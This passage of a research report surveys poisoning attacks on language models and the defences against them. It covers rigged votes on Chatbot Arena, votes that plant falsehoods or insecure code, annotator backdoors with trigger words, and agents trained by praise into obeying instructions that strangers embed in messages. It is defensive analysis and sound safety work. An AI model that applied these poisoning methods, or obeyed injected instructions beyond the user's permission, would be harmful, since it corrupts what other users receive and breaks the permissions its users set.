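This comes to about 10 explorations in 10,000 rounds and 14 in a million. Jun and colleagues prove that the attacker's total effort, measured by how much the rewards change, also grows logarithmically. In a simulation with two options and 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy chose the inferior option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. UCB chose the inferior option in all but two of ten million rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) later showed that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less effort than the one it proposes, and suggested that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly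 at random.

The attack lowers the feedback on the target's rivals. Raising the target's own feedback would take far more manipulation, because the attacker would have to falsify feedback every time the algorithm chose the target. An operator who looks only for suspicious praise could therefore miss a smaller campaign of complaints about the alternatives.

An unprivileged attacker is much weaker than the one in this theory, who can change anyone's reward by any amount. Jun and colleagues say that bounded rewards, such as votes, need a new analysis. Suppose honest users reward the better option 70% of the time and the attackers' target 60% of the time. Unprivileged attackers can't alter honest rewards, so they would have to cast more than a seventh of the votes on the better option to hold its average below the target's 60%. That might be very few votes once the algorithm had almost stopped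 showing the better option, but the attackers would have to keep visiting until the algorithm showed it to them.

A developer can increase the amount of malicious feedback an attack needs by having the model keep exploring. At a constant rate of 1%, a million rounds include about 10,000 explorations instead of 14, and each one gives honest users a chance to correct the average. However, 1% of users then get a random choice.

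### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The votes affect a ranking, not a model's weights, so rigging them isn't feedback poisoning in the strict sense. But the site has published well over a million real votes, which researchers have used to measure attacks on a copy of the ranking. None of the studies described here rigged the live ranking.

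The site combines votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score *r* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. DPO training uses a formula of the same shape.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that the models' anonymity is easy to break. For most models, a simple classifier based on word counts could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether the model had written a given answer to a well-chosen prompt. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared.

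| Target model and change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| llama-13b, from 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet, from 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| claude-3-5-sonnet, from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| gemini-1.5-pro-exp-0801, from 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |

Low-ranked models took fewer malicious votes to move up or down the ranking, largely because they had fewer votes to begin with, just as an answer on a rare subject takes less feedback to change. The attacker had to send more than fifty prompts for every vote because the site rarely picked the target model. A defender could notice those extra prompts.

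*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an attacker to use nearly every prompt to raise a target model's rank. Bradley–Terry fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. For example, if a close rival of the target loses to a third model, the rival's score falls and the target may overtake it. With 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised target models by about ten places on average, against about four for voting only on the target. When the target never appeared, the method still raised it five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

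Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, showed that an attacker can change a model's rank without lying. Using about 100,000 votes, they simulated people who judged answers honestly but asked questions only in a language where their favourite model did well. Prompts in Hungarian lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th, and some models moved after only 500 extra prompts. A developer who trains on feedback faces a similar risk, since users choose which subjects to give feedback on, and checking whether individual votes are honest would not catch it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight, but the drawback is that each vote in the smallest groups then counts the most.

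They also found that the number of manipulations an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, which matches the formula *N*(2*p* − 1). Ten times as many honest votes give about ten times as much protection if the margin stays the same. Even a very large dataset gives little protection when the vote is nearly tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top.

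### Which defences raised the price

Huang and colleagues estimate the price of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

*N* is now the number of actions the attacker takes, and *m* is the maximum number of actions one account can take without being blocked. The three costs are for an account, an action and the classifier that identifies models. An attacker who only wants to downvote an answer doesn't need the classifier. If we assume that each account costs a dollar and can vote once, the attack costs $17 for the rare subject and $201 for the popular one.

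An attack on Chatbot Arena without any defences would cost an estimated 440 dollars, nearly all of it for the classifier. The real site already had bot protection and rate limits, and its developers were adding logins and a CAPTCHA test. Another proposed defence, rejecting repeated prompts, would force the attacker to prepare a new one each time for about 2.20 dollars. At that rate, the 24,000 prompts needed to raise llama-13b by four places would cost roughly 53,000 dollars. An attacker who could recognise the target model some other way, such as through a hidden watermark in its answers, would avoid most of this expense.

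Statistical detection worked less well against attackers who knew about it. Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with the usual pattern. This exposed attackers who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking made the copying detectable, but it also misinformed everyone else.

Min and colleagues had similar results. Temporarily ignoring users who gave the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. A test for unusual voting worked against their stronger attack until the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal. Detection accuracy then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain. They also tried discarding improbable results, such as a weak model beating a much stronger one. The strictest filter still let the target rise six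 or seven places, and it would discard honest votes whenever a weak model gave the better answer.

Changing how votes are combined gave mixed results too. Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models, as a defence against people who enter extra copies of one model to raise another model's ranking. It cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

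Overall, making attackers spend more time or money on accounts and actions looks more dependable than trying to recognise dishonest votes. Weighting accounts by trust is one way to do this, because attackers have to spend that time or money earning the trust.

### Guarantees against any attacker

Testing a defence against known attacks leaves open the possibility that someone will invent a better one. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a limit that no attacker can exceed, even one who sees the model's parameters after every update. The limit applies to the average harm over the long run:

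$$\text{average harm} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\,\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

Here θ stands for the current parameters, *z* for the attacker's false example, θ′ for the parameters after the next update, and ℓ(θ) for the harm. Each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so over a long run the changes in the function λ cancel out and only the harm remains. If the expression in brackets can't exceed some number at any step, the average harm can't exceed that number either. Any λ gives a valid limit, and a computer searches for one that makes the limit as low as possible.

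The guarantee assumes that every incoming example has the same fixed chance of coming from the attacker, that false examples stay within set bounds, such as a limit on their size, and that the honest data keeps the same distribution throughout. The learner must also be simple enough for the calculation to be practical, which so far means estimating an average or training a linear classifier.

In an experiment on reward learning, Bose and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public set of chatbot answers with human scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. BERT, an older language model, turned each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear reward model learned to predict the score from them. The guaranteed limit varied with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with regularisation, which pulls the parameters back towards zero. Poor settings left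 the reward model open to attack, while settings chosen with the help of the limit made it more robust. Developers normally tune these settings for accuracy, so this defence takes little extra work to try.

Assuming that each vote has a fixed chance of being false excludes the easiest attack on the moving average, which is to cast several false votes in a row. If 5% of votes are false, the score averages 0.665 instead of 0.70, but seven false votes in a row still push it below 0.5. An attacker with seven accounts can cast them in a minute.

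Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, deal with bursts by counting false votes instead of assuming a rate. For a claim such as "model A beats model B", they calculate how many forged votes the claim can withstand, with a small, chosen risk of error. If A wins a share ½ + δ of honest votes, each new vote raises that number by almost 2δ, or by δ if the attacker can flip votes after seeing them. When A wins 60% of honest votes, 2δ is 0.2, which gives the same 200 votes per 1,000 as the simple formula.

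The guaranteed number is lower than that because the method also allows for chance. With the paper's settings and a 5% risk of error, an answer with 600 upvotes out of 1,000 would be guaranteed against roughly 110 forged votes. The answer with 28 upvotes out of 40 would get no guarantee, because 40 votes are too few to meet the method's standard even without an attacker. On real Chatbot Arena votes, clearly separated pairs of models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the closest of the four pairs studied could withstand about 200. In replays with 400 forged votes, ordinary confidence intervals supported a false ordering almost every time.

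### What changes in a large neural network

These calculations work best for systems that keep a separate score for each option. In a large neural network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so a vote on one answer can also change others. False votes on related questions might reinforce one another, but honest feedback on neighbouring subjects might also counteract them. The formula *N*(2*p* − 1) can't show which effect will be stronger.

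Half the votes is not a fixed threshold for attacking a neural network either. DPO can magnify a narrow majority, so an attacker may succeed by changing the size of a majority without reversing it. An attacker who does win the majority may still achieve little if training stops early or other reward signals outweigh the votes.

The proofs are similarly limited because they don't cover deep networks. In a linear model with bounded examples, researchers can limit how far one example moves the parameters and follow the effect through later updates. In a deep network, the effect of the same vote depends on the current weights and the rest of the batch. Wang and Chaudhuri left neural networks to future work in 2018, and Bose and colleagues did the same for deep learning in 2025. The 2025 paper's reward experiment used a neural network to prepare the data, but the part that learned from the scores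 was linear.

The theory is too pessimistic because it often assumes that attackers can see the model's parameters after each update. An ordinary user sees only a few answers and may wait months for the next version. The limits that Bose and colleagues calculate still hold against a less informed attacker, but a real attack may need more feedback than the theory implies.

An operator can still use the simple formula to find the subjects where honest votes are fewest and most evenly split. To measure how much false feedback it takes to change a neural network's answers on those subjects, the operator can train copies of the network on real feedback mixed with increasing amounts of false feedback about them. Hillel and colleagues needed only hundreds of interactions to plant a false claim, so the tests should start with small amounts.

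## How votes on a chatbot's answers can change what it says to everyone

Someone who can only ask questions and vote will find it very hard to make a chatbot repeat a falsehood, because a vote can only reward something the model has already produced. Hillel and colleagues at MIT found a way around this in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. Their method works far better for some kinds of content than for others.

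### Getting the model to write the falsehood

The attacker's prompt gives the model a true answer and a false one and asks it to choose between them at random. The attacker upvotes the response if it is the false answer and downvotes it if it is the true one. When the developer later trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer.

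The prompt has to leave the outcome open. If the model never gives the false answer, the attacker has nothing to upvote. If the model always gives it, an upvote has almost no effect, because training can't make a certain answer any likelier. A simplified calculation shows where the best point lies. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability *p* and the true one otherwise. The attacker then gets to upvote the false answer in a share *p* of attempts, and each upvote shifts the model's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to

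$$p(1-p),$$

which is largest when *p* is one half. At a probability of 1% or 99%, it is about 25 times smaller. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears adds the same amount again on average.

Real models come fairly close to an even split. Hillel and colleagues got the false answer from GPT-5 in 43% of attempts and from Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, in 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, the small open chatbot they used for most of their tests, included the false answer in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text around it. So a strong commercial model like GPT-5 will follow this kind of prompt, but the team couldn't test whether votes would change GPT-5 because they had no way to retrain it.

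The effect can spread from the attacker's odd prompts to other users' conversations because training that makes a sentence more likely in one context tends to make it more likely in similar ones. The attacker can make this spread more likely by including in the prompt the question that ordinary users would ask, which trains the model to connect that question with the false answer. Varying the wording of the prompt helped only slightly, and only in some tests.

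Training might also teach the model something narrower, such as which option to pick when a prompt asks for a random choice. A model that learned only this would answer ordinary questions as it did before, so the main thing to look for in the results is how far the effect spreads.

### What the votes changed

The standard training set had 2,000 examples. The simulated attacker supplied 200 of them, and UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated chatbot answers, represented ordinary users' feedback. Hillel and colleagues mostly trained with KTO, a method that uses single up or down votes. Each run took less than an hour on an H100, a chip designed for AI.

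They tried to plant three kinds of content: claims that an invented animal exists, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day, and insecure code. The code skips the check that a program has connected to the genuine server, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. In some tests the model chose between a good answer and a bad one. In others it answered an open-ended question, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether the answer showed the attacker's influence.

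| Content | Training | Test | Share of false or insecure answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO, 200 of 2,000 examples from the attacker | Two options | 5% before, 51% after |
| Invented animal, with the ordinary question added to the attacker's prompt | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 5% before, 65% after |
| Fake financial news | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 34% before, 80.7% after |
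| Insecure code | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 53% after |
| Insecure code | KTO, 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 60% after |
| Invented facts | KTO, 5,000 of 10,000 | Open-ended | 16% after |
| Invented animal | DPO, 200 of 2,000 | Two options | 11% after |
| Invented animal | DPO, 200 of 2,000 | Open-ended | 5% after |

Random guessing would score 50% on a two-option test, so the rise from 5% to 51% means the model went from nearly always rejecting the animal to being about evenly split. That is a big change, but well short of a firm false belief. The fake news result is stronger, though it started from a higher base because Zephyr already tended to make things up when asked about the markets.

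The most worrying result in the table is for insecure code in open-ended answers. The model received only a programming task, with no insecure option to choose, and still left out the security check in 60% of its solutions. A programmer who copied the code might never notice, since the program would work.

For the fake news, Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of false and ordinary feedback. A hundred false examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. When they mixed those hundred with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of false examples, and much less on their share of the total. The team thinks this is because the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while feedback on other subjects does little to push it back.

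If that is right, the experiment tested whether unrelated feedback would dilute the attack, but not whether opposing feedback would counter it. None of the ordinary feedback can have concerned an animal that the researchers had just made up, and probably little of it concerned the false headlines. These are extremely rare subjects, on which a handful of false votes would win even under the simple vote-counting formula. On a subject that honest users also vote on, their votes would counteract the false ones, and the attacker might need far more than a hundred examples. Hillel and colleagues didn't test this, although the amount of honest feedback on the targeted subject matters more to an operator than the total amount of feedback.

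### Where the attack falls short

The attack mostly failed to plant invented facts in open-ended answers. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them supplied by the attacker, the model went back to its original answers when someone simply asked about the animal or the financial news. It repeated the invented facts only in a preliminary run with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, and then in just 16% of answers. An ordinary user is unlikely to supply half of all feedback. Hillel and colleagues expect that more false votes would overcome the model's prior knowledge, but this is an assumption.

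They suggest that code was easier because the model could already write the insecure version, and the votes only had to make it do so routinely. An invented fact has to replace what the model would otherwise say. If this explanation is right, a coding assistant is more exposed than a chatbot that answers factual questions. Choices between familiar alternatives, such as which of two well-known products to recommend, would also be easier to influence than facts.

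The researchers also tested a more powerful attacker, who could put the plain question and the false answer straight into the training data with a positive label. The training set again had 2,000 examples, 10% of them false. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option tests and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers, so KTO can clearly teach a small model new false facts. The ordinary user's attack is weaker because what the model learns from a contrived prompt does not reliably carry over to a natural question.

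The attack was much weaker under DPO. Hillel and colleagues describe the effects as "comparable" to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. They give the 11% "relative to" the untrained model, which could mean a rate of 11% or a rise of 11 percentage points, but the effect is small either way. DPO also needs two answers to compare, so an attacker who can only press a thumbs-up button would depend on the developer to build the pairs.

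The experiment simplified the rest of the feedback system too. A script assembled the attacker's votes into a simulated log, and the developer trained on all of them without filtering. A commercial provider might discard most votes, or use them for something less direct than training the chatbot. Meta used its vote predictors only to help rank candidate answers. This was partly because Nie and colleagues found that the predictions often depended on how satisfied the user had been earlier in the chat, or on the type of conversation, and too little on the quality of the last answer.

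As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a test on a commercial training system. The evidence that an ordinary user's votes can plant content therefore comes from one team and two models with about 7 billion parameters each, far smaller than the models most people use. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it gives little indication of how many votes would be enough against a large provider.

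### Poisoning with prompts alone

Users can still attack a model if its developer ignores their votes but trains it on their prompts, using a reward model to score the answers. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*. Their attacker submits prompts that tend to draw out toxic answers which the reward model nevertheless scores highly. Each prompt contains a trigger, such as a politician's name, so reinforcement learning teaches the model to associate the name with toxic language.

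The attacker has no access to the developer's models, so they have to look for suitable prompts using public substitutes. Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, a much older language model, and a publicly available classifier of offensive language. In one version, they selected existing sentences that produced the desired combination of high toxicity and high reward. In the other, they used an optimisation algorithm to add a prefix that made a toxic answer more likely. This version generally transferred better to other models.

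Their main test used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When optimised prompts made up 1% of the training data, or about 40 of roughly 4,000 prompts, the average toxicity score of the model's answers was 0.078 without the trigger and 0.254 with it. The original model had scored below 0.08 in both cases. They estimate that 2 to 10 attackers could supply enough prompts, based on how many the average user contributed to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

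More poison didn't make the attack stronger. With the trigger present, toxicity was 0.179 with 5% optimised prompts and 0.217 with 50%, both lower than with 1%. The version that used existing sentences raised toxicity only from 0.109 to 0.138 with 1% poison. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the 1% result for optimised prompts was due to chance.

An attacker may be able to achieve part of the effect without choosing prompts carefully. On an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, training on clean prompts gave a toxicity score of 0.056 when the trigger appeared. Adding randomly chosen prompts that mentioned the trigger raised the score to 0.130, and the optimised prompts raised it to 0.252. Random prompts therefore produced more than a third of the rise that optimised prompts did in that test, but they had little or no such effect in several others.

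The reward models in these experiments were small classifiers that measured toxicity or sentiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack depends on the reward model failing to recognise toxic text, and that commercial chatbots might refuse many of the prompts. A better reward model would make suitable prompts harder to find. But a developer who switches from votes to a reward model still has to ask who writes the prompts, and whether the reward model misjudges answers on the subjects those prompts raise.

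### Attackers with an insider's powers

Earlier research assumed an attacker with more control. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator, someone the developer pays to compare answers. The annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the secret word. Anyone who knows the word could then get the finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests.

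The reward model was easy to corrupt. It normally ranked the safer answer higher about 75% of the time, but when the annotator poisoned 0.5% of the data (212 conversations), this fell to about 44% for requests containing the secret word. The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived the full training process only when the annotator poisoned about 5% of the data (roughly 2,100 conversations), which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical for a real attacker.

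In the last stage of training, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the annotator can no longer choose the text or the label. The attack also relied on the developer reusing the annotator's prompts at that stage and not checking for hostile labels. The two researchers warned that curating the data would become harder if developers automatically included feedback from millions of untrusted chatbot users.

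A dishonest annotator can also make a chatbot's answers longer without making them look harmful. *RLHFPoison* (2024), by Wang, Wu and colleagues, describes an attack in which the annotator reverses selected rankings so that the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and the chatbot trained on those scores becomes more long-winded. Honest votes led Meta's thumbs-up predictor to favour long answers too, so a developer who noticed the change would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

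*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who supplies ready-made preference data and can write the answers as well as the labels. The attacker wants the chatbot to praise or criticise something, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, when it answers ordinary questions, and needs no secret word to trigger this. The researchers planted 2,000 pairs in one dataset, making up 4.6% of the data. In 95% of comparisons, the resulting reward model scored the planted praise higher than the answer human raters had originally chosen. For planted criticism, the figure was 80%. For a reward model trained without the planted pairs, the figures were 31% and 14%.

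Further training then amplified the bias. In each round, the chatbot wrote 32 answers to every prompt and was then trained on the one the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, one round doubled the number of answers containing the planted opinion. Training the reward model and the chatbot on separate data weakened the attack.

One of the two datasets in this study took its preferences from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. Baumgärtner and colleagues added their own pairs to the dataset rather than trying to influence the votes. The dataset still shows that strangers' votes can enter a model's training data even if its developer never asked its own users for feedback.

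More recent work suggests that the later stages of training can hide an attack without removing it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors at two points, first in example answers that the model learned to imitate and then in preference data. Clean preference training seemed to remove a backdoor from the first stage, cutting the attack's success rate to nearly zero. But when 0.5% of the refusal examples in the first stage were poisoned, also poisoning at most 1% of the preference pairs used for DPO brought the backdoor back, with a success rate of nearly 100%. A developer who tested each stage separately would have seen little sign of this risk.

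They also tested the attacks on preference data alone, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Under DPO, poisoning 2% of the pairs was enough for complete success. When the model was trained through a poisoned reward model instead, the attack failed even at 5%. This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's earlier finding that 5% was enough. They had also put their poisoned conversations into the first stage, although they say the attack works without this.

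Hillel and colleagues found that the unprivileged attack had only a weak effect under DPO, but this seems to be due to the attacker's limited powers rather than to DPO itself. An attacker who could edit the preference data directly succeeded easily against DPO. The protection could therefore disappear if someone found a better way to get useful pairs into the data.

### Does the number of false examples matter, or their share?

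A provider with millions of users is fairly safe from an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, because nobody can easily supply 5% of its feedback, but its size offers no protection if the attack needs only a fixed number of examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a fixed number, although it covers documents and example answers, not votes.

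Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

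The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

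Rando and Tramèr had concluded the opposite, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. In their tests, two passes over data that was 3% poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data that was 5% poisoned, even though the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. This evidence is weak, because training on the same example twice may affect a model less than training on two different ones.

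Both findings may be right in their own settings. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so they do little to undo the planted behaviour. In reinforcement learning with a reward model, the chatbot has to produce the harmful answers itself and earn high scores for them, while clean prompts keep rewarding safe answers. The vote attack under KTO resembles the first case, so an operator who trains directly on votes should not count on a growing user base to dilute false votes about an obscure subject.

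The figure of 250 still can't be used to estimate how many votes an attacker needs. The attackers in these experiments wrote the training text themselves, chose triggers that nobody else used and aimed for simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive realistic safety training, but they found that more training on clean data gradually weakened one kind of backdoor. If the effect of votes fades in the same way, an attacker might have to keep voting to maintain it in a system that updates several times a day.

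### Agents that learn while they work

A chatbot that learns a falsehood gives bad answers, but an agent can also act on the bad habits it learns. *OpenClaw-RL*, a framework from March 2026, trains agents on live conversations, using people's replies and the results of the agent's own actions as feedback. The paper describes uses from an assistant on one person's device to large cloud deployments.

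Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* that honest approval can make such agents easier to hijack. Suppose a user repeatedly asks an agent to read a message and carry out the task in it, and thanks the agent each time. Later, the user asks only for a summary of a new message, into which a stranger has slipped an instruction to add an outsider to a confidential channel. The agent may obey the stranger, because the earlier praise rewarded it for carrying out the task without showing that this was acceptable only because the user had permitted it.

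They measured how often this happened in five tasks involving files, email and the workplace chat service Slack. For agents that *OpenClaw-RL* had trained by reinforcement learning, the average success rate of the stranger's instructions rose by 3.0 to 39.3 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested MetaClaw, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and has a language model write reusable instructions after each session. With MetaClaw, the rate rose by 14.0 to 48.8 points. In one model, 12 practice conversations raised it from 4.7% to 53.5%.

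A further experiment supports their explanation. They added conversations in which the agent was praised for ignoring an embedded task when the user hadn't asked for it. The stranger's success rate fell from 35.8% to 5.8%, whereas adding the same number of harmless conversations without an embedded task left it almost unchanged, at 35.0%. Additional honest feedback helped only when it addressed the distinction the agent had missed, which fits the suspicion that unrelated feedback does little to counter false votes.

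The researchers simulated the user with fixed messages of thanks or correction, none of them malicious, so the study didn't test feedback poisoning. But an attacker could deliberately give the same feedback, and no single message would look suspicious. In a personal assistant, the damage would affect only the person who gave the feedback. If a developer trained one shared agent on everyone's conversations, a group of users might be able to teach it to obey strangers' instructions when they appear in other people's files.

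Other attacks on learning agents don't use votes or praise. Wang and colleagues describe EvoBreak, in which an attacker gives an agent a series of tasks that are individually harmless but leave it with experience that makes harmful behaviour possible. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes new security rules after each attack it observes. One successful prompt injection was enough to make the defence adopt a rule so broad that it also blocked legitimate requests, and the problem persisted. Only agents that were vulnerable to the original injection were affected. Operators therefore need to scrutinise a system that learns from attacks as closely as one that learns from praise, because an attacker can get caught on purpose to influence what it learns.

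## Limiting the influence of any one user or group

Before training starts, an operator can make all these attacks harder by limiting how much any one person or coordinated group can influence an update. Some defences are simple rules about accounts, while others change the mathematics of training. Most of these defences also weaken or discard some honest feedback.

### Account and rate limits

Counting only one vote per account on each subject stops a single user from voting repeatedly. In the earlier example of a rare subject, an answer has 40 ratings, 70% of them positive, and 17 false downvotes would make most of its ratings negative. With this rule, an attacker needs 17 accounts to cast those votes instead of one.

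In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimated what such accounts cost on Community Notes, where volunteers on the social network X write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. Keeping an account with a verified phone number costs about $3 a month. Each rating takes about ten seconds, which is worth five cents at California's minimum wage. An attack with ten accounts therefore costs $30 for the accounts and 50 cents for the ratings. A CAPTCHA that doubled the time per rating would add only another 50 cents. CAPTCHAs and limits on how many prompts an account can send work better against attacks that need thousands of prompts, like those on Chatbot Arena.

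Stricter identity checks raise the price of an account but also shut out honest people who can't pass them or don't want to. Limits on each IP address penalise people who share a connection, such as students at a university.

Choosing the raters at random is a much stronger limit. If only a random 1% of accounts could rate a given note, an attacker who needed ten ratings would have to control about a thousand accounts, raising the price of the attack from about $30 to about $3,000. X has adopted a less strict version, which Selvam and colleagues helped to develop. Anyone may still rate a note, but X also calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. A chatbot developer could show a disputed answer to random users who didn't write the prompt, though this would take their time and delay the update.

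### Accounts that vote together

Someone who owns 17 accounts will want to use them more than once, so the accounts will tend to vote on the same subjects. If two users each vote on 20 of 10,000 subjects, chosen independently and at random, they will have 0.04 subjects in common on average, so two accounts that share ten are probably connected. X looks for groups of connected accounts among its raters. It may drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change sharply. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if a note's score is then too low.

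Attackers can try to evade detection by using each account only once or by hiding false votes among ordinary ones. The second method worked well in the Chatbot Arena simulations by Min and colleagues. Detection is therefore better at stopping a group of accounts from repeating attacks on different subjects than at preventing its first attack.

Honest people don't pick subjects at random either. A class working on the same assignment, or patients with the same rare disease, will give feedback on many of the same subjects and may well agree about them.

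### Trust weights

An operator can give less weight to votes from new accounts. On the rare subject, honest users have cast 28 upvotes and 12 downvotes, so the attacker has to overcome a margin of 16. If the honest users all have established accounts and each new account counts as one-tenth of a vote, the attacker needs 161 new accounts instead of 17.

An attacker who uses aged or bought accounts still needs only 17. If new accounts cost $1 each, the 161 needed cost $161, so 17 aged accounts are cheaper at any price below about $9.50 each. At $3 each, they cost $51, which means the weighting has tripled the price of the attack, although it raised the number of new accounts needed more than ninefold. A patient attacker can also open accounts and wait. If each account costs $3 a month to keep, 17 cost $612 for a year, but the attacker can then use them on many subjects.

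Trust weights can make the attack easier, because they also discount votes from honest users with new accounts. Suppose half of the 40 honest ratings come from new accounts, and these are also 70% positive. The honest margin shrinks from 16 votes to 8.8, and nine aged accounts can overcome it. Before introducing trust weights, an operator should check how many honest votes on each subject come from accounts that the system would trust.

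Account age is a weak basis for trust because an attacker can create accounts and wait. A record of paid use costs more to fake, but relying on it gives paying customers more influence. An operator could also trust users who have often agreed with the majority, but an attacker can build that record by voting honestly on popular subjects, and an honest user with unusual views never gets one.

### Influence caps

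An influence cap limits how much one account or group can affect a model update, whatever feedback it submits. A cap per account prevents a user who votes thousands of times from outweighing hundreds of occasional voters. It also reduces the influence of enthusiasts, who may know the product best. An attacker can get around a per-account cap by using more accounts, so the operator also needs a cap for each subject.

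*Solidago* (2022) describes such a cap on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare videos. Tournesol's users had asked it to value people whom the system had no reason to trust yet, so these people keep a minimum say. For each video, however, the extra influence that they receive together can't exceed

$$2 + 0.1 \times \text{total trust of the video's raters}.$$

If all 40 honest raters on the rare subject have full trust, this comes to 6 votes. The margin is 16, so no number of new accounts can vote the answer down.

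Accounts needed to sink the answer with 28 upvotes and 12 downvotes:

| Rule | Using new accounts | Using aged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts count equally | 17 | 17 |
| New accounts count one-tenth | 161 | 17 |
| New accounts count one-tenth, and half of the honest raters are new | 89 | 9 |
| New accounts count one-tenth, with Tournesol's cap on their total | No number is enough | 17, or 10 with help from 61 new accounts |

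The cap also applies to honest newcomers, so if a hundred people joined because a real fault had affected them, their combined votes would count for no more than the attacker's.

A limit on how far users' combined feedback on a subject can move the model should cover a period of time, not just each update, because small changes add up when updates are frequent. If each update can raise the odds of an answer by up to 10% and the model updates five times a day, the odds can rise about 28-fold in a week.

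### Answers that the user dictated

The vote attack by Hillel and colleagues depends on a prompt that supplies the false answer. A developer can block this version by comparing each answer with the user's prompt and discarding votes on answers whose main claims came from the prompt. Looking for particular phrases, such as a request to flip a coin, would not be enough, since Hillel and colleagues also used prompts that asked for a random bit or proposed a game. The developer could also ask the model the question without the supplied answer and discard the vote if the model would almost never give that answer.

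Chatbot Arena already applies a related rule, which excludes votes from its ranking if the conversation mentions a model's name, because the voter may have known which model was answering. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* points out that an attacker could evade this rule by asking the model to encode its name. Likewise, someone planting a falsehood could paraphrase it, spread it over several messages or lead the model towards it with questions. The filter is probably weakest against insecure code, which models can already write without seeing an example.

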